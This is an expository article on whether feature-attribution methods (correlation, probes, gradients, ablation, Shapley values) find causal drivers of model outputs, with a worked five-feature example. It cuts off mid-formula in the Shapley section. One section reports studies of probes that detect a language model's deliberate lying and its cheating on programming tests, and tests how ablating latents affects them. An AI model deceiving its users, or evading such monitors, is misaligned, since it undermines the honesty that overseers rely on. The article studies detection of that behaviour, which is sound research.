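# Splitting a model's features into drivers and non-drivers of an output, and whether the split is causal

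## Features, outputs and causal influence in a model

A machine-learning model computes its output from many variables, and people who use or study such models often want to know which of them are responsible for a particular output. They usually list a few features as apparent drivers and count the rest, which in a language model can number tens of thousands, as non-drivers. People then act on the list. For example, a bank tells a rejected applicant what to change, or an engineer suppresses a feature inside a language model in the hope of stopping some behaviour.

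Whether that works depends on how the list was made. Some researchers pick the features whose activity correlates with the output, some divide the credit for the output among the features, some take gradients, and some switch features off and see how the output changes. These criteria produce different lists, so "driver" and "non-driver" mean little without a stated criterion. The bank and the engineer both need to know which features have causal influence. A feature has causal influence on an output if intervening to change the feature, then letting the rest of the computation run, changes the output. An association is only a statistical relation between the feature and the output in data collected without intervention.

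### Input features and latents

A feature is any variable that the model's output may depend on. The simplest features are parts of the input, such as age or income in a table of patients, or a word in a prompt.

Internal features are harder to find. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and for each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers called the activation vector. The entries of this vector, called neurons, make poor features because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. The usual explanation is superposition. On this view, an internal feature is a direction in the space of activations, and a network can store more features than its activation vector has entries if their directions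 overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that supplies candidates for such directions. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation vector x into a much longer list z of non-negative numbers, almost all of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds an approximation x̂ of the original vector from that list:

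z = σ(Ex + p)

x̂ = Dz + q

Here E and D are matrices, p and q are constant vectors, and σ is a nonlinear function, for example one that replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts E, D, p and q to make the squared distance between x and x̂ small, usually with a penalty on the sum of the entries of z to keep z sparse. Each entry zⱼ is the activity of one latent, the matching column dⱼ of D is that latent's decoder direction, and the set of latents is the feature dictionary. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) uses dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for two small Gemma 3 models from Google.

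Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat a latent as having two parts. The encoder weights determine when it becomes active, and the decoder direction determines what it then adds to the activation vector. Most published descriptions of latents cover only the encoder, by summarising what the texts that most activate a latent have in common. Liu and Deng object that such a summary is correlational, because it doesn't show how the model's computation would change if the latent were inactive.

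The reconstruction also leaves something over. Written out in full,

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + q + r,

where r = x − x̂ is the reconstruction error. The later layers of the model work on x, with r included, so an experimenter who swapped x for x̂ could change the output before touching a single latent. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, avoid this by keeping the error term in place whenever they edit a latent. Even so, r limits what any list of latents can deliver. If it carries something on which the output depends, no latent gets the credit.

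### The output as a single number

A language model outputs a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. The output is therefore thousands of numbers, so anyone asking what drives it must first choose a single measure. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should continue with "Mary". One could measure the logit of "Mary", its probability, the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", or whether "Mary" ranks first.

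The choice of output changes which features count as drivers. Suppose a feature raises the logit of every name by the same amount, because a name should come next in the sentence. That feature drives the logit of "Mary" but has no effect on the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John".

Logit differences and probabilities can also give different pictures of a component's effect. A logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. On prompts of this kind, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports an average logit difference of about 3.5, which makes the right name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives a more extreme example, in which going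 from 99% to 99.9999% adds less than one percentage point of probability but requires the logit to rise by 9.22. In experiments on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) finds that interventions at the last token of the subject appear more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

The gap can be even wider with a yes-or-no measure, such as whether the model's answer changes. Nourbakhsh and colleagues study multiple-choice questions, and their main measure is a margin, the logit of the correct letter minus the highest logit among the wrong letters. They chose some of the latents they tested with an adapted version of HalluSAE, a method for detecting hallucinations. Intervening on these latents at the final token moved the margin considerably, by 1.76 on average (ignoring sign), but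 only 17 of 3,650 interventions changed the model's answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several measures, and they trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree. They warn that this difference can rise either because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's fell, and that an edit that merely damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit.

### Interventions

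With a number to watch, the experimenter runs the model, changes a feature, and runs the model again. For an input feature the change is a matter of entering another value. For a latent it means moving the activation vector along the decoder direction,

x′ = x + (t − zⱼ)dⱼ,

where t is the activity that the experimenter wants the latent to have. Nourbakhsh and colleagues use this one formula for zero ablation, mean ablation and steering, and it fits patching as well. The four interventions differ only in the choice of t:

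- Zero ablation sets t to 0, which removes the latent's contribution.
- Mean ablation sets t to the latent's average activity over some set of data.
- Steering sets t to zⱼ + s, which adds s times the decoder direction to whatever was there.
- Patching sets t to the activity that the latent had on another prompt.

If a latent has activity 6 on the current prompt, 1 on average and 2 on the other prompt, then zero ablation subtracts 6dⱼ, mean ablation 5dⱼ and patching 4dⱼ, so the three may give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation because, they argue, zero has no special meaning for an activation. This argument seems weaker for latents, which are usually zero.

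In patching, the experimenter saves activations from one run of the model and writes them over the activations in another. This gives the experimenter control over what changes. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but not the language or the type of question, while patching in activations from an Italian version of the prompt changes the language but not the landmark. The method works the same way on whole activation vectors and single latents.

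The result of editing a feature can be called causal because the experimenter has the whole model and can repeat the same run with only that one change, so any later difference comes from the edit. Knowing what a feature represents is no substitute for this test. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) requires any causal claim to be tested by intervening on the feature and measuring the change. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) makes the same point with a toy model whose true features are known. An SAE recovered those features with a precision of 1.00, but the result was still correlational because it only showed that the directions matched.

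A single intervention that shows no effect is weak evidence that a feature does nothing. In one check from the same toy study, the latent that best matched a feature pointed in the opposite direction. Steering it "on" pushed the model into a region where its output stage clips values to zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0.0, even though the latent did influence the output.

### Causal irrelevance

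Stronger evidence would have to cover every case. A feature is causally irrelevant to an output if no change to it, whatever the other features are set to, changes the output. For a model f and a feature i this means that

f(xᵢ, rest) = f(xᵢ′, rest)

for every pair of values xᵢ and xᵢ′ and every setting of the rest. The notion goes back to work by Galles and Pearl in 1997 on structural causal models, which are systems of variables linked by equations. *Agent Incentives* (2021) restates it so that it covers every set of other variables one might hold fixed, including none at all, and a feature that acts on the output only by way of a later feature therefore still counts as relevant. *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (2024) gives a version for systems with chance in them, in which an intervention must leave the probability of the outcome unchanged. Saha, Rathore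 and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, apply the idea to neural networks by treating the network itself as a structural causal model.

Under this definition, a single setting of the other features in which the output changes is enough to show that a feature matters, but proving it irrelevant requires showing that the output stays the same in every setting, including combinations that never occur in the data. For a model with five on/off features, there are 16 settings of the other four, few enough to check by hand. For a dictionary of 16,000 latents, there would be 2 to the power of 15,999, even if each latent could only be on or off. Researchers who cannot read the answer off a formula have to rely on criteria that take less computation but can give wrong answers.

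### Influence on the prediction and influence on the event

Everything so far concerns the model's output, not the event it predicts. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, using age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. In this model, greater age raises the predicted risk, while higher blood pressure and a wider waist lower it.

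If someone enters a higher blood pressure for one of these people and leaves the rest of the record unchanged, the predicted risk falls. The blood pressure entry therefore has a causal influence on the model's output, but this is no reason to raise the person's actual blood pressure. Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of the model, so it has no causal influence on the prediction, though it may still affect survival.

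Papers use "causal" both for effects in the process that generates the data and for effects inside a model. *FADO* (2026), a method for tabular data, reserves the word for the effect of manipulating a feature in the data-generating process, and calls attribution "predictive" when it concerns what a model uses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) holds that gradient-based methods, which estimate a feature's effect from the slope of the output, are associational and become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. Guo and colleagues use a gradient to estimate the effect of an intervention without such assumptions. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the interventions act on different things. Guo and colleagues edit the activations of a model whose computation they can inspect and rerun, and for that purpose the origin of the data does not matter.

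The kind of influence someone needs to know about depends on their goal. An applicant assessed by a bank's model needs to know what changes the model's output. A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what affects the disease, which experiments on the model alone can't establish.

### The five-feature model

A small model with known wiring makes it possible to compare the criteria against a correct answer. It has five features, a, b, c, d and e, each either on (1) or off (0), and its output is

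y = 2a + c + d − cd.

The product cd equals 1 only when c and d are both on. Because the formula subtracts this product, c and d together add 1 to y, the same as either one alone. This is a simple case of redundancy, in which each feature is a backup for the other. Features b and e do not appear in the formula. With all five features on, y = 2 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 3.

In the data, a, c and e behave like independent fair coins, b always equals a, and d always equals c. The wiring and the data together look like this:

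| Feature | In the data | Change in y when it goes from off to on | Can it influence y? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | fair coin | +2 in every setting | yes |
| b | always equals a | 0 in every setting | no |
| c | fair coin | +1 if d is off, 0 if d is on | yes |
| d | always equals c | +1 if c is off, 0 if c is on | yes |
| e | fair coin | 0 in every setting | no |

Under the definition of causal irrelevance, b and e are irrelevant to y, but a, c and d are not. Choosing a different output measure can change which features are relevant. If the measure were whether y is at least 2, only a would be relevant, since c and d together never contribute more than 1.

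The model shares two difficulties with real models. First, feature b does not affect the output but always occurs with a, so observation alone cannot tell them apart. An SAE would also struggle with this pair because, as Zhao notes, an objective based on reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together. The five-feature model avoids that problem because its features are already separated. Second, only 8 of the 32 possible combinations occur in the data, and none has c on and d off, so the data cannot show what c can do without its backup, d. Language models have backups too. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads, components that move information between tokens, which take over a task when an experimenter ablates the heads that normally perform it.

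The formula gives the answer as a, c and d, but a researcher with a real model has only correlation and probe scores, Shapley values (a rule for sharing credit), gradient attribution, and experiments that remove or add features. Which of these criteria recover a, c and d, and what does each get wrong?

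## Choosing features by correlation and by probes

The easiest way to look for drivers is to record how active each feature is on many inputs and pick the features whose activity varies with the output. This requires no intervention, and researchers usually search a feature dictionary this way. As Guo and colleagues point out, they then steer or ablate the features they find, and so use association as a guide to causal influence.

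### Three scores from observed data

The simplest score is the correlation between a feature's activity xᵢ and the output y,

r = cov(xᵢ, y) / (sd(xᵢ) · sd(y)),

where cov is the covariance and sd the standard deviation. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the two have no linear relation.

A second score, Cohen's d, compares a feature's activity on two groups of inputs, such as texts in which a model reasons step by step and texts in which it doesn't. It is the difference between the feature's mean activity in the two groups, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. The division makes features on different scales comparable. A feature with mean activity 3 in one group and 1 in the other, and a standard deviation of 2, has a d of 1.

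The third score comes from a linear probe, which predicts the output as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights to minimize prediction error, and each feature's weight is its score. If the researcher instead trains the probe on whole activation vectors, the weights form a direction w in activation space, and latent j gets the score |w·dⱼ|, which is large when its decoder direction dⱼ lies along w. A probe on one feature adds little information beyond the correlation, since its weight β equals r · sd(y)/sd(xᵢ).

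A probe can be very accurate without finding anything the model uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives several reasons. The probe may pick up something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech. Later layers may never use the property, even if it is present. And a flexible enough probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise.

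### The scores on the five-feature model

In the five-feature model's data, b always equals a and d always equals c, so the formula simplifies to y = 2a + c. A fair coin has a variance of 1/4, so y has a variance of 4 × 1/4 + 1/4 = 5/4 and a standard deviation of 1.118. The covariance of a with y is 2 × 1/4 = 1/2, so their correlation is 0.5 / (0.5 × 1.118) = 0.894. The same steps give 0.447 for c. Features b and d have the same correlations with y as a and c, respectively.

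| Feature | Correlation with y | Mean difference, y ≥ 2 against the rest | Mean difference, y = 3 against the rest | Weight in a probe on this feature alone | Can it influence y? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.894 | 1 | 2/3 | 2 | yes |
| b | 0.894 | 1 | 2/3 | 2 | no |
| c | 0.447 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | yes |
| d | 0.447 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | yes |
| e | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

All the scores correctly leave out e, but none can separate b from a. Correlation ranks b, which doesn't affect the output, above c and d, which do, so no cut-off on the correlation gives the right list. A cut-off of 0.5 selects a and b, and lowering it to 0.1 adds c and d.

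The mean difference also depends on how the researcher divides the inputs. If the first group contains every case with y ≥ 2, then c and d are on equally often in both groups and score 0. If it contains only the cases with y = 3, c and d score as high as a does.

A probe trained on all five features at once has a different problem: the weight it gives b depends on the training method. The probe predicts y perfectly as long as the weights of a and b add up to 2 and those of c and d add up to 1. One perfect probe puts weight 2 on a and none on b, and another does the reverse. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, so with a small penalty it gives a and b about 1 each, and c and d about 1/2 each.

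In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty in a language model. They trained a logistic-regression probe on true and false statements and varied the penalty on its weights. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but the 30 top-ranked latents changed. Their overlap with the unpenalised probe's top 30 (shared latents divided by all latents on either list) was 0.62 under a weak penalty and 0.07 under the strongest. They therefore left this probe out of their main experiment.

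Penalising the probe can also help. In *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), unpenalised probes decoded their target, but their directions failed under intervention. On a toy transformer, this happened even with exhaustive data. Ridge probes were largely faithful to the network, though the researchers had used interventions to select them.

One might try to get rid of b by asking whether each feature still helps to predict y once all the others are known. Significance tests in multiple regression work this way, and so does knockoff selection, which compares each feature with an artificial substitute. But anyone who knows b already knows a, so a adds nothing:

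P(y | a, b, c, d, e) = P(y | b, c, d, e)

for every combination in the data. The same argument removes b because a is known, c because d is known, and d because c is known. Feature e was never informative. The test selects nothing at all, although a and c between them determine y completely. It has excluded b at the price of every real driver.

### What observed data leave open

More data of the same kind would not help, since the same eight combinations would keep coming up. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this for a language model's activations. Here H is a prompt's activations, F(H) is the output that the later layers compute from them, Δ(H) is the edit that an intervention adds, and ū is the average edit over prompts. A score is observational if it depends only on the joint distribution of activations and outputs, as correlations, mean differences, rank tests and probe weights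 do.

The proof starts from the directions in which the observed activations differ from one another. Call the space of these directions V, and let ζ be a vector perpendicular to all of V. Now take one observed activation x₁ and define a second function,

F*(x) = F(x) + ζ·(x − x₁).

For any observed activation x, the difference x − x₁ lies in V, so the added term is zero. F and F* therefore give the same output on every observed prompt and get the same observational scores. But the slope of F* is the slope of F plus ζ everywhere, so replacing F with F* changes the average effect of the intervention by ū·ζ. If ū lies partly outside V, we can choose ζ to make this change any number, positive or negative, so observational scores can't determine the size or sign of the effect.

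In the five-feature model, a and b only ever change together, so an edit to b alone leaves V. The alternative functions are

y* = y + t(b − a),

with any number t. All of them match the data. With t = 0 this is the true model, and with t = 2 it becomes 2b + c + d − cd, in which a and b have swapped roles. With t = −5, turning b on would lower the output by 5.

The result depends on assumptions about the model and the functions that count as possible. The later layers must be a fixed, smooth function of the edited activations, and neither the function nor its slope may grow too fast. The intervention must keep the SAE's reconstruction error in place. The score must measure the model's own output, though it may include added noise that averages to zero. The proof therefore does not cover a score computed against human labels. The most important assumption is that adding any linear function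 plus a constant to a possible function gives another possible function.

The last assumption is the most open to dispute, because it allows functions that no trained transformer may ever compute. A researcher who could rule out enough of them in advance might be able to recover the effect from observation, but this would take fairly specific knowledge. Guo and colleagues note that limiting how quickly the slope can change does not help, because F* has the same curvature as F. In the five-feature model, even knowing that exactly three features matter would not be enough, because b could still take the place of a.

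The argument also requires an edit that moves activations outside the directions in which they were observed to vary. If activations varied in every direction, V would be the whole space and no such edit would exist. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, no group of evaluation prompts had more than eleven members, so the activations in a group differed in at most ten directions, while an activation vector in the largest model has 3,584 entries. For the median steering edit, over 99.9% of its length lay outside the observed directions. These results apply to the small groups they used. A much larger sample could cover more directions, and they don't claim otherwise.

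None of this makes the effect unknowable. Anyone who has the model's weights can compute the slope of F directly.

### Why a probe and an intervention disagree

Even data that cover every direction would not turn a probe's weight into a causal effect. Guo and colleagues compare two predictions for the same intervention. The probe-implied change ρ is what the probe predicts if one treats its weight as an effect. For a probe that takes a single score from the activations,

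ρ = κβ,

where κ is the average amount by which the edit moves that score and β is the probe's weight. The other prediction is the first-order effect α, the average over prompts of the edit multiplied by the gradient of the output,

α = average of Δ(H)·∇F(H).

Their difference splits exactly into three terms:

ρ − α = S + O − G.

Two more symbols are needed to write them out. Let g be the average gradient, and let v describe how all the activations move, on average in the data, when the probe's score rises by one. Then

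S = κ(β − v·g)

O = (κv − ū)·g

G = average of (Δ(H) − ū)·(∇F(H) − g).

S is the Stein residual, which can arise when the output is nonlinear in the activations. The probe fits a straight line through the observed outputs, and the slope of that line can differ from the average slope of the curve. Suppose an activation is −1 or 1 equally often and the output is its cube. The line from (−1, −1) to (1, 1) has slope 1, but the cube has slope 3 at both points. For an edit that adds 1, the probe predicts a change of 1, the first-order effect is 3, and S is −2. S is zero if the output is linear in the activations, or if the activations are normally distributed with variation in every direction.

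O is the omitted-variable term, named after the error in regression. When the probe's score rises in the data, other parts of the activation tend to rise too. The probe's weight includes their effects, but the intervention changes only what it edits. For example, a probe on feature b has weight 2 because a comes on whenever b does, but editing b alone changes nothing. So ρ is 2, α is 0, and O accounts for the whole difference between them.

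G, the edit-gradient covariance, is nonzero when the size of the edit varies across prompts together with the model's sensitivity to it. Steering adds the same vector every time, so G is zero. Ablation removes whatever activity is present, and a typical latent is inactive on most prompts and strongly active on a few. Suppose an activation x is 0 or 2 equally often, the output is x²/4, and the intervention sets x to 0. The probe's line has slope 1/2 and the average edit is −1, so ρ is −1/2. But the gradient is 1 when x is 2 and 0 when x is 0, so α is −1 and G is −1/2.

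In this last example, the probe's prediction is right. Setting the activation to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half of the inputs, an average change of −1/2. The first-order effect overestimates the change because the curve flattens as the activation decreases. The identity measures how far a probe is from the first-order effect, but only interventions can show which prediction is closer to the real change.

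Probes on language models often use only the activation at the prompt's final token. If a latent is active earlier in the prompt but not at that token, the identity implies that the probe will predict no effect from ablating it, whatever the true effect is.

### Tests on four language models

Guo and colleagues tested both predictions on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each model. The SAEs had between 16,384 and 131,072 latents. The prompts came from eleven tasks: capitals (as open and as multiple-choice questions), national languages, birthplaces, occupations, antonyms, last letters of words, word pairs to continue from examples, John-and-Mary sentences, addition and subtraction. The output was the log-probability of the right answer, measured in standard deviations within the task. They used 7,063 prompts to choose latents and a separate 1,755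 to measure effects.

They computed every quantity within groups of prompts that shared a task, an answer and a length. Without this grouping, differences between answers and between prompt lengths would have made up a median of 63 to 82% of a probe's weight, depending on the model.

They chose candidates with FDFI, an observational method that allows for dependence among latents. FDFI removes the correlations between the latents, scores the importance of the uncorrelated versions, and maps those scores back to the original latents. The table gives the main results by model, where a pair is one latent on one task.

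| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs chosen by FDFI | 46 | 230 | 457 | 23 |
| First-order effect as a share of the probe's weight, median | 4.6% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Ablations whose sign the gradient predicted | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Ablations whose sign the probe predicted | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Effect of ablating gradient-chosen sets minus that of FDFI-chosen sets | 0.290 | −0.209 | 1.380 | 0.206 |

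For latents chosen by FDFI, the median ratio of steering's first-order effect to the probe's weight was 2.8 to 4.6%. Sampling noise in the weights could also produce small ratios, but simulations with noise alone gave median ratios of 6.7 to 22.6%. The Stein residual and the omitted-variable term were both of the same order of magnitude as the weight.

The evidence on direction is weaker. The weight and the first-order effect had opposite signs in 22 to 36% of pairs, but noise alone would have produced more disagreement. Of the 141 pairs in which both differed significantly from zero, 27 had opposite signs.

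The measured effects of steering matched the gradient almost perfectly. Guo and colleagues took the latents with the largest probe weights and moved each by a quarter of a standard deviation of its score. In all 380 pairs, the gradient was closer to the measured effect than the probe was. Such a match is nearly guaranteed for edits this small, because a gradient is the rate of change in the limit of small steps. The median edit changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. The probe's failure is more informative, as its weights were about 130 to 400 times as large as the measured effects.

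Larger steps test the gradient approximation more strictly. When the added displacement was as large as the latent's maximum observed activity, the gradient still had the right sign for 93 to 98% of pairs. At five times that displacement the approximation broke down, and the measured response per unit differed from the gradient by more than half the gradient's size for 65 to 74% of the FDFI-chosen pairs. The gradient was still closer to the measured response than the probe was for at least 95%.

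The single-latent ablations are the most direct comparison, and Guo and colleagues fixed their design in advance. Where the ablation had any effect, the gradient predicted its sign in 91 to 97% of cases and the probe in 17 to 35%. The probe scored below the 50% expected from guessing because a prediction of exactly zero counted as wrong, and the probe predicts zero whenever the latent is inactive at the final token. Under ablation, about 30 to 37% of the pairs in GPT-2 and the two Gemma models had a noticeable first-order effect but a probe-implied change of zero or nearly zero.

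Probes that averaged a latent's score over the whole prompt mostly fixed this problem. They still overstated the first-order effect and gave the opposite sign in 16 to 54% of cases.

The gradient predicted the size of ablation effects less well. Its predictions correlated with the measured changes at 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama, but only about 0.6 in the Gemma models. The probe's correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.42.

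In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that FDFI ranked first raised the probability to 0.353, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the first edit was four times as large. Guo and colleagues selected this example using a rule that required the gradient-chosen set to have done better, so it only illustrates the gap.

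The fairest test of a rule for choosing latents uses prompts that played no part in the choice. Guo and colleagues used several rules to select sets of up to ten latents per task, then ablated each set on held-out prompts. Sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank test or probe weight in all 28 combinations of model and task, and larger effects than sets chosen by mean difference in 24 of them.

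The gradient-chosen sets did better than the FDFI sets in 23 of the 28 cases, but on Gemma-2-2B the FDFI sets had the larger average effect, and the uncertainty interval for the overall difference included zero. So this experiment doesn't establish that gradients choose better sets than a good observational method. The design also favoured the gradient rule, because that rule looked for the set with the largest predicted ablation effect and the researchers then measured ablation effects.

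They designed this comparison, the tests at large displacements and several others after seeing the aggregate results. The Llama figures come from only 23 pairs. The advantage over correlation and probe weights is consistent enough to be credible despite these reservations, at least for one layer in each of four fairly small models.

### A probe for truth

Tiwari and colleagues asked a similar question about a probe that researchers use to detect lying. They instructed the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively, then had it call factual statements true or false. The probe is a direction in the layer 20 activations that separates true statements from false ones. The output was the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False", and a flip is a change in its sign.

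They ranked the 16,384 latents of an SAE once by alignment with the probe, |w·dⱼ|, and once by the average size of the output's gradient with respect to each latent. The top 100 latents in each ranking had 12 in common, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. The rankings are therefore related, but most of the latents best aligned with the probe are not among those the output is most sensitive to.

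Then they ablated sets of latents. Sets that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers with 16 latents and 27% with 54. Latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and random ones 1%. The model kept answering "True" or "False", so the ablations had not simply broken it. Probe-only latents moved the probe's reading about five times as much as latents that ranked high on both lists.

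The gap narrows on new data. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the latents on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half, shared latents flipped 12.2% of answers and probe-only latents 8.5%. The shared latents also had an advantage because the researchers had chosen them partly for the output's sensitivity to them, but that doesn't fully explain the gap. In a comparison of sets of 16, latents chosen by gradient alone flipped only 5.4% of answers, slightly fewer than the 6.1% for latents chosen by alignment alone. Ablating an inactive latent has no effect, even if the gradient with respect to it is steep.

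Ranking latents by their alignment with the probe also ignores how active they are. Latent j contributes zⱼ(w·dⱼ) to the probe's reading, but the ranking uses only w·dⱼ. Tiwari and colleagues therefore trained a selection that used both factors to find the latents that best reproduced the probe's reading on actual prompts. Its top 16 latents flipped 17.6% of the answers, while the shared set flipped 12.1% in the same comparison. Removing the entire probe direction flipped 18.1%.

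This selection used no gradients, and its only information about the model's answers came from the probe. The result considerably weakens the case against probes, because the probe's direction did have causal influence and most of the loss came from choosing latents only by their alignment with that direction.

Removing the shared latents flipped the answers to 90 of 800 statements, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These latents push the answer towards "True" regardless of the facts, so removing them did not make the model honest. With larger sets, the effect peaked at 31% with 96 latents and dropped to 10% with 126, because the later ones pushed the other way. Counting flips also misses smaller changes in the logits, as in the multiple-choice experiments of Nourbakhsh and colleagues.

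Ranking latents cannot identify what a probe uses when most of that signal is missing from the SAE's reconstruction. Tiwari and colleagues found this with a second probe, which detects cheating on programming tests in another model, Qwen3-8B. The reconstruction carried only 26% of the probe's signal, and the reconstruction error carried the rest. Ablating the latents most aligned with the probe flipped about a third of its predictions on the reconstruction but almost none on the real activations.

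### Latents that respond to wording

Many claims about reasoning latents come from selecting latents by mean difference. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested such latents in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They measured each latent's highest activation in each text and kept the 100 latents with the largest Cohen's d between step-by-step solutions and ordinary web text. In the main experiments, these latents had an average d between 0.68 and 1.04, so they separated the two kinds of text quite well.

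The two kinds of text also differ in vocabulary, since written-out reasoning is full of words like "wait" and "let". Ma and colleagues inserted a few of the words that most activated a latent into text that contained no reasoning. Activity rose significantly in 45 to 90% of the latents, depending on the combination. This range includes small effects and counts each latent by its strongest response across several ways of inserting the words. Large effects appeared in 23 to 66% of the latents in the main experiments.

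For the latents that did not respond, the language model Gemini 3 Pro wrote two kinds of counterexample: text that activated the latent but contained no reasoning, and paraphrases of real reasoning that barely activated it. Ma and colleagues examined 248 latents this way and found none that met their definition of a genuine reasoning feature. That definition is strict, and a language model both wrote the counterexamples and made the final classification. Ma and colleagues also do not rule out that reasoning is spread over many latents, in which case no single latent could meet the definition.

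They partly attribute this to how SAEs work. Suppose the activations for reasoning consist of a fixed component for some typical word and a variable component spread over many directions. A penalty on latent activity tends to remove the many small contributions and keep the one large one. In their simplified model, the surviving part of the variable component shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. The dictionary then contains a good latent for the word but none for the reasoning, so a search by mean difference finds the latent for the word.

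These results concern what activates a latent, which Liu and Deng associate with the encoder. A latent that responds to "wait" could still drive the output. When Ma and colleagues steered Gemma-3-12B with three of the latents, at twice their maximum activity, accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Steering this strong may simply have damaged the model, but the result does show that a latent can be mislabeled and still affect the output. Choosing latents by mean difference rules out neither a wrong label nor a lack of influence.

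### Association as a way to find candidates

The usual defence of correlation is that it only has to shorten the list of features worth testing, not prove influence. Guo and colleagues accept this and use observational scores only to find candidates. Their results partly support this use. FDFI chose stronger sets than the gradient method on Gemma-2-2B, but on the other three models its sets had well under half the average effect of the gradient-chosen ones. The activity-weighted selection of Tiwari and colleagues is stronger support. In the five-feature model, a lenient cut-off on the correlation discards e but keeps b along with all three drivers, and a single intervention on b would then show that it is not a driver.

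The reply works only if the first filter keeps the real drivers, and a correlation filter may drop them. Suppose an output is 1 when exactly one of two independent fair coins is heads, and 0 otherwise. Each coin has a correlation of 0 with the output, yet turning either one over always changes the output. Testing each feature given all the others would find both coins, but it fails on the duplicates in the five-feature model. A filter therefore needs more than one score to catch both kinds of driver.

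Saving computation is also a weaker reason to use association than it used to be for researchers who have the model's weights. The gradient method needs one backward pass per prompt, and each analysis by Guo and colleagues took at most about two hours per model on a single graphics processor. Association still has its clearest advantage when researchers have only records of inputs and outputs and cannot run the model.

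## Sharing credit among input features

The test that selected nothing in the five-feature model, because each feature was redundant once the others were known, appears in older research on choosing inputs for a classifier. Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, made it one part of a three-way classification. They compare features by what they add to an optimal classifier, which knows the full distribution of the data and always predicts the most probable class:

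- A feature is strongly relevant if removing it alone makes the optimal classifier less accurate.
- It is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant, but adding it to some subset of the other features improves the optimal classifier for that subset.
- It is irrelevant if neither holds.

Their example has five on/off features. X₄ is always the opposite of X₂, X₅ is always the opposite of X₃, and the eight possible cases are equally likely. The class is 1 when exactly one of X₁ and X₂ is on. X₁ is strongly relevant, X₂ and X₄ are weakly relevant because either can replace the other, and X₃ and X₅ are irrelevant. Older definitions divided features only into relevant and irrelevant, and they handled this example badly. Under one definition all five features were relevant, under another none were, and under two others only X₁ was. John, Kohavi and Pfleger had already used the same example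 in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (1994) to argue for two degrees of relevance.

This kind of redundancy is common. If a table uses four on/off columns to record which of four colours an item has, any three columns determine the fourth, so no single column is strongly relevant.

In the five-feature model, features a, b, c and d are weakly relevant, e is irrelevant, and none is strongly relevant. Feature b is in the same class as a because the classes concern prediction. They describe the data, and a researcher can apply them without training a model.

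Even for building a classifier, knowing which features are relevant doesn't determine which ones to use. Kohavi and John consider a label that is 1 if X₃ is on or if X₁ and X₂ are both on, with all eight combinations equally likely. All three features are relevant, but a learner that can only predict 1 when all of its chosen features are on does best with X₃ alone, at 87.5% accuracy.

### The Shapley value

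Someone who wants to explain a particular output usually needs to know how much each feature contributed to it. The best-known way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing a payoff among the players of a cooperative game. The features are the players, and the payoff v(S) is the output one would expect if only the features in the set S were present. With n features in total, feature i receives

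φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

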